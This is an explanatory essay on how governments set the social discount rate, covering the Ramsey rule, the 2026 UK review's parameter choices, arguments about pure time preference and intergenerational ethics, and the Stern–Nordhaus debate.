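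A defender of neutrality can say that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. Broome answers with an example in which a man would live to 80. Adding a woman to his world, by assumption, makes it no worse. If the man instead dies at 60 and the woman gains more than he loses, the world improves, so it is still no worse than the original. Yet the only differences from the original are that the man has lost twenty years and a supposedly neutral person has been added. Her existence has cancelled out the harm to him, which a neutral addition should not be able to do.

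Climate change will kill many people and alter the size of the population for centuries. If changes in population can absorb these harms, nobody could be confident that climate change is bad overall. Broome considers that absurd and concludes that analysts must value population, even though they don't yet know whether extra people make the world better or worse. Rabinowicz (2009) responds in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* that the intuition can be defended if it is interpreted correctly. Broome allows that we may have no duty to create people even when doing so would make the world better.

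The disagreement may matter less for policy than it does in philosophy. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, dispute the idea that the disagreement leaves governments seriously ignorant about what to do on climate. Kuruc and colleagues report that different views often recommend the same policy, even when population changes, and suggest testing a policy under both the total and average views. But Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues, using a standard climate-economy model in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, found that the choice between these two views makes an important difference to decisions about cutting emissions. The views are likely to differ most on extinction risks. On the total view, the 800,000 extra lives in the example would add to the programme's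 value as long as they were worth living, while on the average view they would do so only if they were better than the average life.

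## What determines the social discount rate?

If analysts take the population as given, the social discount rate depends on how much people will have to consume at different dates and how much good a little more would do them. The Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg, combines the two. It is named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a nation should save. A nation gives up consumption now to have more later both when it saves and when it builds a sea wall, so the answer to Ramsey's question also supplies a discount rate.

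### Deriving the Ramsey rule

Write c_t for consumption per person in year t, and u(c_t) for the well-being it brings. A planner adds up well-being over all years, giving each year a weight:

W = u(c₀) + e^(−δ) × u(c₁) + e^(−2δ) × u(c₂) + …

Pure time preference, δ, sets the weights. At 0.5%, well-being in a hundred years has a weight of about 0.61.

Suppose the government takes one pound from each person today and gives each person x pounds in year t. How large must x be to make up for the loss? With u′(c) again standing for the well-being that one more pound brings, W stays the same if x × e^(−δt) × u′(c_t) equals u′(c₀), which means that

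x = e^(δt) × u′(c₀) / u′(c_t)

To go further, economists have to assume how fast the value of an extra pound falls as people grow richer. They usually assume a constant elasticity, so that each 1% rise in consumption lowers the value of an extra pound by about η%, whether the person is rich or poor. (British documents write η as μ.) The function with this property is

u(c) = (c^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η), or ln c if η is 1

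The value of an extra pound is then u′(c) = c^(−η), and substituting this gives

x = e^(δt) × (c_t / c₀)^η

If consumption per person grows at a steady rate g, then c_t / c₀ = e^(gt), and so

x = e^(δt) × e^(ηgt) = e^((δ + ηg)t)

The social discount rate is therefore δ + ηg, the rate at which a pound given up today has to grow to leave society as well off as before.

Here δ makes up for the wait, and ηg, which the Treasury calls the wealth effect, makes up for people being richer by then. At 2% growth, consumption per person doubles in about 35 years. If η is 1, an extra pound at that point does half as much good as it does now, so x has to be £2. A δ of 0.5% raises x to about £2.40.

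In Ramsey's own problem, r was the return on capital, and a nation should save more as long as that return exceeded δ + ηg. Governments that use the rule to appraise projects need only the right-hand side. Freeman and Groom stress that the rule can apply even if the economy isn't on Ramsey's best path. They also read W as what a government should aim for rather than how a typical consumer behaves, and this affects which evidence they use to choose the numbers.

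### The British figures

HM Treasury adopted the rule in 2003 and added a term for catastrophic risk. Here is its calculation next to the one in the 2026 review:

| | From 2003 | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 2% | 1.5% |
| Wealth effect, η × g | 2% | 1.875% |
| Catastrophic risk | +1% | none |
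| Rare disasters | none | −0.5% |
| Total | 3.5% | 1.875% |

The changes to η and g almost cancel out. Nearly all of the fall comes from the treatment of catastrophes, which used to raise the rate and now lowers it. Freeman and Groom separately add a percentage point for the riskiness of public projects, so the headline rate fell by much less, from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). They left δ at 0.5%, the median answer in their survey, although many economists and philosophers think it should be zero.

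### Forecasting growth

Growth is the least philosophical part of the formula, because people can eventually measure it. The old figure of 2% was the average for 1949 to 1999. Consumption per person in the UK grew by about 2.9% a year between 1976 and 2000, but by 0.8% a year between 2001 and 2025, and by 0.3% a year in the last ten of those years. One respondent to the review's survey wrote that "no-one expects real per capita consumption growth of 2% p.a. anymore".

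The old figure also made appraisals inconsistent, because some departments had already lowered the growth forecasts they used to estimate benefits. A department could assume slow growth in passengers' incomes when forecasting demand for a railway, but fast growth in incomes generally when discounting the fares.

To get 1.5%, Freeman and Groom started from forecasts of total economic growth, chose 1.75% a year for the next 30 years, and subtracted 0.25 percentage points for population growth. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, expects output per person to grow by 1.4% a year over the next five years, 1.7% in the 2030s and 1.4% after that. These forecasts are for output, but the rule uses consumption growth, which can differ from output growth.

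The figure looks optimistic compared with growth so far this century. Average past growth matches it only if the period starts around 1988, which includes the rapid growth of the late 1980s. If growth stayed at 0.8%, the wealth effect would be 1% instead of 1.875%, and the total in the table would fall to 1%.

### What η measures

In the Ramsey rule, η measures aversion to inequality between generations. The higher it is, the less an extra pound counts when it goes to a generation richer than ours. It can also measure aversion to inequality within a generation, because it determines how much a pound is worth to a rich person compared with a poor one today. It also measures aversion to risk. Someone with an η of 1 would accept a guaranteed income of about £28,300 in place of an even chance of £20,000 or £40,000. With an η of 2, they would accept about £26,700, because they give more weight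 to the possibility of the lower income.

This is how η affects the value of a pound and the discount rate, with δ at 0.5% and no adjustment for disasters:

| η | £1 to someone twice as rich | £1 to someone half as rich | Rate if consumption grows 1.5% a year | Rate if it shrinks 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50p | £2.00 | 2.00% | −0.50% |
| 1.25 | 42p | £2.38 | 2.38% | −0.75% |
| 1.5 | 35p | £2.83 | 2.75% | −1.00% |
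| 2 | 25p | £4.00 | 3.50% | −1.50% |

A higher η raises the rate if people in the future are richer than we are and lowers it if they are poorer. So in a growing economy, a strong dislike of inequality is a reason to do less for future generations. At an η of 1.25, a government moving money to someone half as rich could lose up to 58% of it on the way and still do some good. By the same reasoning, it should be reluctant to take money from people today to benefit descendants twice as rich.

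One number may not suit all three purposes. Before the review, the Treasury used 1.3 to compare rich and poor people today but 1 to compare the present with the future. Freeman and Groom consider these two kinds of inequality distinct, but recommend 1.25 for both as a convention that keeps appraisal simple. Using the same number for risk is harder. They cite work by Johannes Emmerling and colleagues, who gave risk aversion its own parameter and needed a value of about 7.3 to match the returns on risky assets, compared with 1.5 for aversion to uneven consumption over time.

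### Estimating η

One source of evidence is income tax. Suppose that a country designs its tax so that everyone gives up the same amount of well-being. If η is 1, a flat percentage achieves this. If η is higher, the rich have to pay a larger share of their income, because each pound matters less to them. The formula is

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

If a person pays 20% of their income in tax, and 30% on the last pound, the implied η is about 1.6. Groom and David Maddison applied the method to the UK and got about 1.5 from recent tax schedules and 1.57 from those of 1949 to 2010. Taxes are at least a whole society's choice, but governments also set them to raise revenue, avoid discouraging work and win elections. In addition, no one can test the assumption of equal sacrifice separately from the formula.

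Other estimates come from what people do with their own money. People with a high η dislike uneven consumption, so they shift little of their spending from one year to another when interest rates change. Groom and Maddison estimated η at about 1.6 from UK data on spending and interest rates, and at 2.2 from the share of their property that people insure. Insurance is weak evidence here because people buy it for themselves, often without understanding the contract well, whereas the rule is about what a government should do for everyone.

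Surveys of life satisfaction come closest to measuring diminishing marginal utility directly. Richard Layard and colleagues compared reported satisfaction across incomes in a British household survey and estimated η at about 1.3, with a margin of error that included 1. The method works only if rich and poor people mean much the same thing by a score of seven out of ten.

Pooling the British estimates gives about 1.5, with a confidence interval of 1.44 to 1.61. In its February 2026 guidance, HM Treasury cited both the pooled figure and Layard's but used 1. Economists surveyed by Moritz Drupp and colleagues recommended 1.35 on average, with a median of 1. The median in the 2026 survey was also 1 among all respondents, but 1.4 among the experts.

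Freeman and Groom chose an η of 1.25 because they give most weight to social choices, life satisfaction and informed opinion, and less to private saving and insurance. Their reasons for giving private behaviour less weight are good, but they don't by themselves lead to 1.25, since the tax and life-satisfaction estimates are all higher. Expert opinion brings the figure down. An η of 1.5 would add almost 0.4 percentage points to the discount rate.

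### Catastrophes and disasters

The UK government explained that a high value for the old catastrophic-risk term means society should consume more in the near future, because damaging shocks may be coming. This makes sense if the catastrophe leaves nobody to enjoy the benefits. In that case, a 1% chance each year that society will end has the same effect as adding about one percentage point to the discount rate.

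But a yearly risk of 1% implies a 63% chance that society will end within a century. The 1% figure goes back to a 1992 calculation by the economist David Newbery, and Britain's annual death rate, also about 1%, seemed to support it. Freeman and Groom reject the comparison. When people die, others are born, and a flood barrier will protect whoever lives behind it.

Most disasters leave survivors poorer, so an extra pound does them more good. A war or severe pandemic that halved consumption would double the value of an extra pound if η were 1. The chance of such a disaster is therefore a reason to save more for the future, which means a lower discount rate.

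Freeman and Groom illustrate the effect of disaster risk over ten years, with η at 1 and expected growth of 2% in normal times. Without disasters, the discount rate is 2.46%. If there is a 2% chance that consumption will instead shrink by 5% a year for the whole decade, the rate falls to 2.26%. Part of the reduction comes from lower average growth, and the rest from the extra value of money in the bad case. The effect grows with η and with the length of the slump. If the economy recovers quickly, as it did after Covid, only the benefits that arrive during the slump are worth more.

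The recommended reduction in the UK discount rate is half a percentage point, within a plausible range of zero to one percentage point. Growth data from calm decades can't show how large the reduction should be, because the disasters that matter most may not have happened in those decades.

### When the discount rate is negative

The Ramsey rule gives a negative discount rate if consumption per person falls fast enough. With δ at 0.5% and η at 1.25, this happens when the fall is more than 0.4% a year. If consumption per person fell by 1% a year for a century, a pound at the end would be worth about £2.12 today.

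Fleurbaey and Zuber (2013), in *Climate Policies Deserve a Negative Discount Rate*, argue that climate policy may justify a negative rate even without a century of economic decline, which few forecasters expect. Growth is uncertain, and cutting emissions pays off most in the scenarios where climate change does the most damage.

Suppose that in a hundred years there is a 90% chance that people will consume four times as much as we do, and a 10% chance that they will consume half as much. Suppose also that δ is zero and η is 1.25. A benefit of £100 is then worth about £18 today in the rich scenario and £238 in the poor one. A policy that pays £100 in either scenario is worth about £40 today, which corresponds to a discount rate of 0.9%. A policy that pays £1,000 only in the poor scenario has the same expected benefit of £100, but it is worth £238 today, which corresponds to a discount rate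 of about −0.9%.

The result depends on benefits arriving when people are poor. A richer world has more buildings and farmland to lose, so climate damage could be greatest in the scenarios with the most growth. In the 2023 version of DICE, a widely used model of climate and the economy, Lint Barrage and William Nordhaus assume that the returns to cutting emissions tend to be higher when the economy does well. If they are right, this argument from uncertainty about growth does not justify a negative rate for climate policy.

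Fleurbaey and Zuber also point out that the poorest people may be the most vulnerable to climate change. The usual value of g is based on average consumption, which may be a poor guide to the victims' consumption. For example, people who consume £40,000 a year might pay today for a policy that protects farmers living on £10,000 a year a century from now. Even if the farmers are four times richer than their ancestors, they will consume only a quarter as much as the people who paid. With η at 1.25, a pound is worth 5.7 times as much to the farmers, which is equivalent to a discount rate of about −1.7%.

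This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it supports helping poor people today even more strongly. If the farmers' ancestors now live on £2,500 a year, a pound is worth 32 times as much to them as to the people paying. A government that won't send them money could still have reason to cut emissions, especially if its own emissions cause the harm. But it would have to explain why it gives so much more weight to poverty in a hundred years than to poverty now.

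Negative rates have appeared in official guidance for another reason. In 2020 a Dutch government working group recommended −1% for the risk-free part of its discount rate because inflation-adjusted interest rates were negative. Yields on British government bonds were negative too. Freeman and Groom attribute those yields largely to the Bank of England's bond purchases and to pension rules that pushed funds to buy bonds, so the yields are weak evidence that people were expected to become poorer.

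### From 1.875% to 2%

The Ramsey rule holds only under simplifying assumptions. Freeman and Groom warn that it is "not an accounting identity", which would be true by definition. The rule assumes known growth and leaves out how consumption is spread among people at each date. It also applies only to projects too small to change the economy's growth, because a larger project would change the discount rate used to evaluate it.

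They therefore compared the 1.875% with other evidence. Yields on inflation-linked government bonds were slightly above 2% at middle maturities, and their survey and other governments' guidance also supported a rate of about 2%. They recommended 2% before any allowance for project risk. How much weight each source deserves is a matter of judgement, because nobody ever observes the true social discount rate, even in hindsight, so nobody can check which method came closest.

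Raising a constant discount rate from 1.875% to 2% cuts the present value of a benefit due in a century by about 12%. Uncertainty in the parameters has a far larger effect. Freeman and Groom consider values of 0 or 0.5% plausible for δ, 1 to 1.5 for η, 1% to 1.75% for g, and −1% to 0 for disasters. Together, the lowest values give a rate of 0% and the highest give about 3.1%. A benefit of £1 million due in a hundred years would be worth £1 million today at the lower rate and about £46,000 at the higher one.

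The parameters are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges. Even so, the spread fits poorly with their advice that analysts stop testing results at other discount rates. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare. A single rate makes projects easier to compare, but a minister who sees only one result cannot tell whether a different, equally defensible η would have reversed it.

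## Should someone's well-being count for less because they live later?

Half a percentage point of the British discount rate is pure time preference, δ, which gives well-being less weight the later it occurs. This reduction compounds over time. Suppose two people suffer the same painful illness, one today and the other in 500 years. A δ of 0.5% gives the later illness about 1/12 of the weight of the earlier one, and a δ of 1% gives it about 1/145. A δ of 1% therefore implies that a government should save one life now rather than 144 in 500 years, even if it knows that those people will exist and that their lives will be as good as ours.

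### The case for impartiality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that, judged impartially, "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" (quoted in Lauwers 2014, *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*). Later English economists used harsher language about pure time preference, the practice of giving well-being less weight because it comes later. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" and blamed a weak imagination, A. C. Pigou blamed a defective "telescopic faculty", and Roy Harrod called it "a polite expression for rapacity" (quoted in Arrow 1995, *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*).

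The argument against counting later well-being for less is that a moral judgement may treat people differently only if they differ in some way that matters morally. Being poorer is such a difference, but living later is not, because a headache hurts as much in 2150 as it does now. People who reject utilitarianism can also accept this argument. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive δ*, notes that John Rawls, utilitarianism's best-known critic, also saw no grounds for pure time preference.

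In *Discounting for climate change*, Greaves reports another argument from Tyler Cowen. Suppose Sarah could live either in this century or in the next, that she would be slightly better off in the next, and that the choice affects nobody else. The later life is better for her and worse for no one, so it is the better outcome by the Pareto standard. A positive δ can reverse this ranking. If her lifetime well-being would be 80 now or 85 a century later, a δ of 1% reduces the 85 to about 31. Hardly anyone could live in either of two centuries, but a clinic that stores an embryo for decades creates a similar case over a shorter period.

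Pure time preference also gives strange results for the past. If δ is 1% and applies to the past as well as the future, one death in 1526 was as bad as 145 deaths in 2026. If it applies only to the future, people's judgements change as time passes. At the same rate, a government today would rather save 100 lives in 2126 than 200 lives in 2226. We can predict that people in 2226 who discount only their own future will count both groups equally and think we chose wrongly. Greaves thinks this kind of regret is arguably less serious than making a plan that a later government would try to reverse, because by 2226 it will be too late to change anything.

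Many of the people whose well-being governments discount are already alive, which Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) treats as a decisive argument. A girl born this year may still be alive in 2106. A δ of 1% gives her pain at age 80 less than half the weight of her grandfather's pain today, although both are citizens now. An adult who cares less about her own old age is expressing a preference about her own life. Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across* (2019) accepts that anyone who values satisfying preferences has some reason to respect that one, even if it is irrational. This reason does not apply when the gains and losses fall on different people, because there is no such preference to respect.

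### How much would people today have to save?

Arrow found the case for impartiality reasonable but still concluded that δ must be positive, mainly because setting δ to zero would seem to require far too much sacrifice from people alive today.

He used a very simple economy, which Ramsey had already studied. Each unit of capital produces r units of output a year, however much capital there is, and people either consume the output or add it to the capital. If they save a share s of output, capital grows at a rate of s × r, and so does consumption, which means that g = s × r. On the best path, the return on capital equals δ + ηg. Replacing g with s × r gives

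r = δ + η × s × r, and so s = (1 − δ/r) / η

If δ is zero, the best share of income to save is 1/η, whatever the return on capital. Arrow took η to be at most 1.5, which implies that people should save at least two-thirds of their income. He called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". Ramsey had admitted that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest.

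Here is the share of income that people should save in this economy if capital returns 5% a year:

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 80% | 64% | 32% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 27% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 20% | 16% | 8% |

Some economists, including Partha Dasgupta, respond by raising η and keeping δ at zero. But with an η of 2, near the top of the British estimates, people would still have to save half their income. Lowering that to 20% requires an η of 5. An extra pound for someone twice as rich then counts only as much as 3p for the poorer person, and a government that believed this would have to redistribute income drastically today.

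Arrow's own solution doesn't work much better. He tentatively suggested a δ of about 1%, which in the table lowers the saving share from 67% to 53%. With η at 1.5, lowering the share to 20% would take a δ of 3.5%. Few defenders of pure time preference want a rate that high, which would give well-being a century from now about a thirtieth of the weight of ours.

A larger part of the problem is that the economy in the example has no technical progress and its thousandth machine adds as much to output as the first, so people can always make their descendants richer by saving more. In real economies, much growth comes from new technology, and extra capital eventually earns less. Greaves reports that assuming more technical progress lowers the best rate of saving, and a rough calculation suggests by how much. Suppose that technology drives growth and that owners of capital receive a share k of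 national income. Once the economy is growing steadily, the best share to save is k × g/r. With δ at zero, r equals ηg, so this is k/η. If k is a third and η is 1.5, people should save about 22% of their income after replacing worn-out capital. That is more than most rich countries save but far less than two-thirds. A country that started with too little capital would have to save more for a while.

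Cowen and Parfit also argue that, even if the sacrifice is excessive, we can value future well-being as much as our own without having to produce as much value as possible. People usually accept that a stranger's child matters as much as their own without accepting that they must give away most of their income to strangers' children. If there is a limit to what one generation owes to others, governments can state it directly. Pure time preference is a poor substitute because it reduces the weight of future harms even when preventing them requires little sacrifice. For example, a δ of 1% implies that it isn't worth one person putting up with a headache today to spare 100 people the same headache in 500 years.

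### Caring more for those close to us

Parents are allowed to spend money on their own children even if it would do more good for somebody else's. Arrow thought that morality similarly allows each generation to give its own well-being extra weight, because people have obligations to themselves as well as to others. Mogensen develops a version based on family ties, which he calls discounting for kinship. The next generation are our children, the one after that our grandchildren, and the tie weakens with each step. He adds that this needn't imply that distant people have lower moral status. He cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but doesn't think other people matter less than she does.

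This is a better reason for a positive δ than impatience, because it rests on relationships that most people do think important. But it cannot justify a constant rate. Parfit pointed out that we owe some concern even to complete strangers, and surely at least as much to our own descendants, so the weight on later generations may fall for a while but has to level off. Mogensen calculates that at a constant δ of 1.5%, one person today counts for as much as 1,710 descendants living 500 years from now. Anyone who accepts this on grounds of kinship should also value one of us above 1,710 strangers alive now, which he considers excessive loyalty to the clan. He suggests that the weight should never fall below about 1/500. It would do so after about 420 years at a constant δ of 1.5%, and after about 625 years at 1%.

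In Arrow's version, the weight falls only once, after our own generation. If we count every later generation half as much as ourselves, people in 2126 and 2226 matter equally to us, whereas a δ of 1% a year makes people in 2126 matter 2.7 times as much as people in 2226. Arrow thought a survey by Maureen Cropper and colleagues supported his version, because respondents gave benefits in 100 years only a little more weight than benefits in 200 years.

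Arrow then tried to recover a constant rate in another way. No generation controls what the next one does with its inheritance, so each decides how much to save by guessing how much its successors will save. In the model he used, from a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, the generations end up saving roughly as much as they would if everyone discounted at a constant rate. Arrow took this as a foundation for a positive δ. But the generations save this way because they cannot bind one another. Each would prefer its successors to treat all later generations alike, so the constant rate doesn't express anyone's view of how much later people matter.

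Family feeling may not justify much discounting even in the near term. The Cato Institute quotes a postscript to the Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government. In the postscript's example, a grandparent who uses a δ of 1.5% would have to tell a grandchild that consumption 50 years later deserves less than half the weight of the grandparent's own, simply because it comes later. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn replied that caring less about more distant descendants isn't necessarily unethical. Both points seem right, and together they suggest a weight that falls little over the first two generations and more over the next several.

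Kinship also leaves out people we have no ties to. Bjørn Lomborg has asked whether rich countries should cut emissions to help poor countries' future inhabitants or spend the money on their present ones. Most people in rich countries are unrelated to either group, so kinship gives them no reason to prefer the one living now. Mogensen answers that climate policy is a decision for humanity as a whole, and that the next generation are humanity's children and none of them is a stranger to it. He gives the example of two mothers who can together save two of three drowning people. Each mother has a child in the water, and the third person is a stranger. Together they have most reason to save both children, although neither has any reason of her own to prefer the other's child to the stranger.

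The example is persuasive for a world treaty, but national governments do most cost-benefit analyses, and they do have strangers to consider. Mogensen keeps the floor of 1/500 even for humanity as a whole, since it would be arbitrary to drop it just because we have not discovered people on other planets.

Parfit also thought that kinship makes no difference when we inflict grave harm rather than fail to provide a benefit. Mogensen disagrees, because killing one's own child to save five other people seems worse than killing a stranger to save them. If so, that gives us an extra reason to protect our children, but it doesn't obviously make it more acceptable to leave leaking waste for people in 2500.

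Finally, people are permitted, but not required, to favour themselves. A parent may put a child's interests above her own, and a generation may do the same for its descendants. Mogensen thinks people have a duty to favour closer relatives over more distant ones, but that morality permits much more favouritism than this duty requires. An analyst who uses a positive δ to reflect partiality is therefore mostly exercising a permission on the public's behalf, which raises the question of whether the public wants that.

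### Following what citizens want

According to the argument from democracy, officials should weigh the future as citizens do. Many studies have found that people discount their own future well-being, so on this view officials who use a δ of zero are spending public money according to ethics the public doesn't share. William Nordhaus made a similar complaint about the Stern Review, accusing it of adopting "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". Stephen Marglin worked out a more generous version of the argument in 1963. Arrow describes Marglin's citizens as caring about other people alive today, their own descendants and other people's descendants, so a government that follows their preferences may do a good deal for the future.

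But the studies mostly concern the choices people make about their own lives, not how much they think strangers born in 2150 matter. Cropper's survey did ask about other people, and its results don't fit a constant discount rate.

Even if a better survey found that most voters cared half as much about people living a century from now as about people alive today, it would be odd to build that preference into the analysis. If a poll found that most voters cared half as much about people in Cornwall as about everyone else, the Treasury would not halve the benefits of a Cornish flood barrier. It would report the full benefits and leave ministers to decide. People living in 2126 have even less protection from neglect than people in Cornwall, because they cannot vote against today's government.

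Voters have the authority to decide how much to do for the future. But a statistic showing that they already care less about people in 2126 doesn't help them decide whether they should.

### Endless generations

Economists often assume for simplicity that there will be no last generation. If all generations are weighted equally, total well-being is then infinite whether each generation has a well-being of 1 or 2, so comparing totals cannot show that 2 is better. Arrow gives the example of an investment that only the first generation can make, where each unit it gives up yields a small benefit every year forever. However small that benefit is, its total is infinite and the loss is finite, so under equal weights the first generation should always give up more.

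Tjalling Koopmans, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, showed that the trouble goes deeper than totals. In work that began in 1960, he considered every possible way of ranking endless streams of consumption. Lauwers sets out the five conditions in his theorem:

- Continuity: if no generation's consumption changes by more than a tiny amount, the stream's place in the ranking doesn't jump.
- Sensitivity: what the first generation gets makes a difference in at least one case.
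- Independence: if two streams give some generations the same consumption, the ranking doesn't depend on what that shared amount is.
- Stationarity: if two streams start with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward by one period leaves their order unchanged.
- Monotonicity: a stream that gives every generation at least as much as another is at least as good.

Koopmans proved that any complete ranking that meets all five must compare streams by

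(1 − β) × [u(x₁) + β × u(x₂) + β² × u(x₃) + …]

where x₁ is the first generation's consumption, x₂ the second's, and so on, and β is between 0 and 1. Since β equals 1 / (1 + δ), δ has to be positive. None of the conditions mentions impatience, but together they require it.

Independence allows the ranking to add generations up separately, and stationarity makes the weight change by the same factor from each generation to the next. Continuity then rules out equal weights. For example, one stream might give the first generation 1 and all the others 0, while another gives the first 0 and all the others ε. With equal weights, the second stream is better for every positive ε, even a billionth, but the first is better when ε is zero. This jump in the ranking violates continuity.

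Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, presented a result that he credited to Menahem Yaari. As Lauwers restates it, no complete ranking of infinite streams of well-being can satisfy continuity (applied here to well-being), finite anonymity and strong Pareto together. Finite anonymity, which expresses equal treatment, means that swapping the well-being of two generations leaves a stream equally good. Strong Pareto means that raising one generation's well-being without lowering any other's makes the stream better.

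An example shows how strong Pareto, finite anonymity and continuity conflict. Suppose the well-being levels in an endless line of generations include every fraction from 0 to 1, and the first generation is at 0. By strong Pareto, raising the first generation to 1 and leaving everyone else alone is an improvement. Reshuffling the original levels gives almost the same result. The first generation rises to 1, a generation at 1 drops to 0.99, one at 0.99 drops to 0.98, and so on down to one at 0.01, which drops to 0. By finite anonymity, the reshuffled stream is exactly as good as the original. It also differs from the improved stream by at most 0.01 for any generation. Smaller steps can make this difference as small as we like, so by continuity the improved stream is only as good as the original, which contradicts strong Pareto.

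Continuity is the easiest condition to give up, since it is partly a mathematical convenience. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that without it, a complete ranking can satisfy both equal treatment and strong Pareto. But William Zame in 2007 and Lauwers in 2010 showed that nobody can construct such a ranking explicitly. Mathematicians can prove that one exists only with tools such as the axiom of choice, which give no formula for deciding between two policies. In practice, anyone who wants equal treatment and strong Pareto has to accept a ranking that doesn't compare some pairs of streams. Graciela Chichilnisky weakened equal treatment instead. Her rule adds a discounted sum to a term for how well off people are in the very long run, so neither the present nor the distant future alone determines the ranking.

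These theorems are a real difficulty for a theory of value that covers every possible world, but they provide almost no support for the rates that governments use. The human race will eventually die out, so real streams of well-being have an end. Dasgupta observes that even if the future were endless, any positive δ, however small, would satisfy the theorems. A δ of 0.0001% per year, for example, would give well-being in 500 years 99.95% of the weight of ours.

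Koopmans had an ethical preference for treating generations equally. In his Nobel lecture he said that discounting merely denies distant generations a permanently higher level of consumption, because providing it would require too great a sacrifice from the present: "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin." Lauwers replies with the example of a community that lives off a forest. It can cut the forest sparingly and have a well-being of 0.25 in every period forever. Or it can live at 0.1 for a number of years while the forest expands, at 1 for the same number of years while it fells the trees, and at 0 ever after. With δ at 1%, the best plan of the second kind takes about 80 years for each stage and has a discounted average of about 0.30, so it ranks above the sustainable plan. Here discounting allows people to ruin all later generations for 80 good years, which is worse than denying them a higher level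 of consumption.

### A zero δ still leaves a positive rate for money

Someone who rejects pure time preference can still discount future money, because expected economic growth is a reason to do so. Broome (1994), in *Discounting the Future*, thinks most philosophers and economists would agree with each other if they distinguished discounting well-being from discounting money.

In the British calculation, setting δ to zero would lower the rate from 1.875% to 1.375%, before any allowance for project risk. A benefit of £1 million due in a century would then be worth £255,000 today instead of £156,000. It would still lose almost three-quarters of its value, almost entirely because the calculation assumes that consumption per person will grow by 1.5% a year. Someone who believes that people in 2126 matter as much as we do can accept this discount if they expect that growth to happen.

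## Should the rate follow market returns or ethical judgement?

The British calculation builds a discount rate out of judgements about well-being at different dates. An analyst could instead look up what investments earn. Arrow et al. (1996) distinguished these two methods in *Intertemporal equity, discounting, and economic efficiency*, a chapter for the UN's climate panel. The prescriptive approach starts from ethical judgements about how people today should value effects on future generations, and the descriptive approach starts from the trade-offs over time that people actually make. Both use the Ramsey rule, r = δ + ηg. A prescriptive analyst chooses δ and η and calculates r, while a descriptive analyst takes r from the market and looks for values of δ and η that reproduce it.

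Prescriptive analysts usually favour the social time preference approach, and descriptive analysts the social opportunity cost approach, but the two distinctions are not the same. Analysts are prescriptive or descriptive according to the evidence they use, while the two approaches measure different quantities. Social opportunity cost is what the money would earn elsewhere. Social time preference is how much extra consumption later would make up for losing some now. An analyst can estimate time preference from ethics or from the interest that savers accept. US officials used the interest that savers accept in 2003. The yield on ten-year Treasury notes had averaged 8.1% since 1973 and inflation 5.0%, leaving a real return of 3.1%, which became the American rate of 3%. Freeman and Groom now class this as an opportunity cost rate because nobody derived it from a view of social welfare, though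 they had earlier classed it as a time preference rate.

### Stern against Nordhaus

The best-known dispute between the two approaches began with the 2006 Stern Review, by the economist Nicholas Stern. It concluded that cutting emissions quickly would cost about 1% of world output a year, and that doing nothing would cost at least 5%. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who developed the DICE model, replied in 2007 that this conclusion depended on an unusually low discount rate. Here are their figures for the Ramsey rule:

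| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth in consumption per person, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| £1 million due in a century is worth | £249,000 | £4,700 |

The difference in δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, though people often describe the dispute as one about δ. The other 2.7 come from Nordhaus's higher η and faster growth. Stern's δ of 0.1% represents the yearly chance that humanity will come to an end, not people's impatience, and implies a probability of about 9.5% within a century.

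Nordhaus's main objection was that people can earn far more than 1.4% on other investments. He chose δ and η together so that his model would roughly reproduce the returns on capital that he observed. He also argued that Stern's values lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will reduce world consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards, forever. With η at 1, well-being is ln c, so each year's loss is about 0.001 units of well-being, however rich people are. With δ at 0.1%, the total loss as seen from 2006 is

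0.001 × e^(−0.001 × 194) / 0.001 ≈ 0.82

Giving up a share x of one year's consumption now lowers utility by −ln(1 − x), which equals 0.82 when x is 56%. People in 2006 should therefore have been willing to give up more than half of a year's consumption to spare people at least twelve times richer a loss of 0.1%. With Nordhaus's parameter values, they should have been willing to give up about 0.003%.

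Half of the 0.82 comes from losses after about 2890, so this is mainly an objection to adding up damage over an endless future. But Stern did that too, by assuming damage would continue after his model ended in 2200.

The descriptive approach also has problems. Nordhaus, quoted by Freeman and Groom, compares his method to that of a marine biologist, who can study what sea creatures eat without judging whether it is fair. The comparison works for predicting how an economy will behave, but it is much less convincing for recommending a policy, because a government that uses the market rate to decide how much harm to prevent is treating that rate as the right one.

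It is also hard to infer δ from market rates. The descriptive analyst calculates it as r − ηg, so any mistake about growth, risk or tax causes an error in δ. The choice of asset also matters. If η is 1.25 and g is 1.5%, as in the 2026 British review, a bond yield of 2% implies a δ of about 0.1%, while a 5% return on capital implies about 3.1%. Different combinations of δ and η can also produce the same rate. A δ of 0.1% and an η of 2.7 would give the same 5.5% as Nordhaus's values, but if growth fell to 1%, his values would give 3.5% and the alternative 2.8%.

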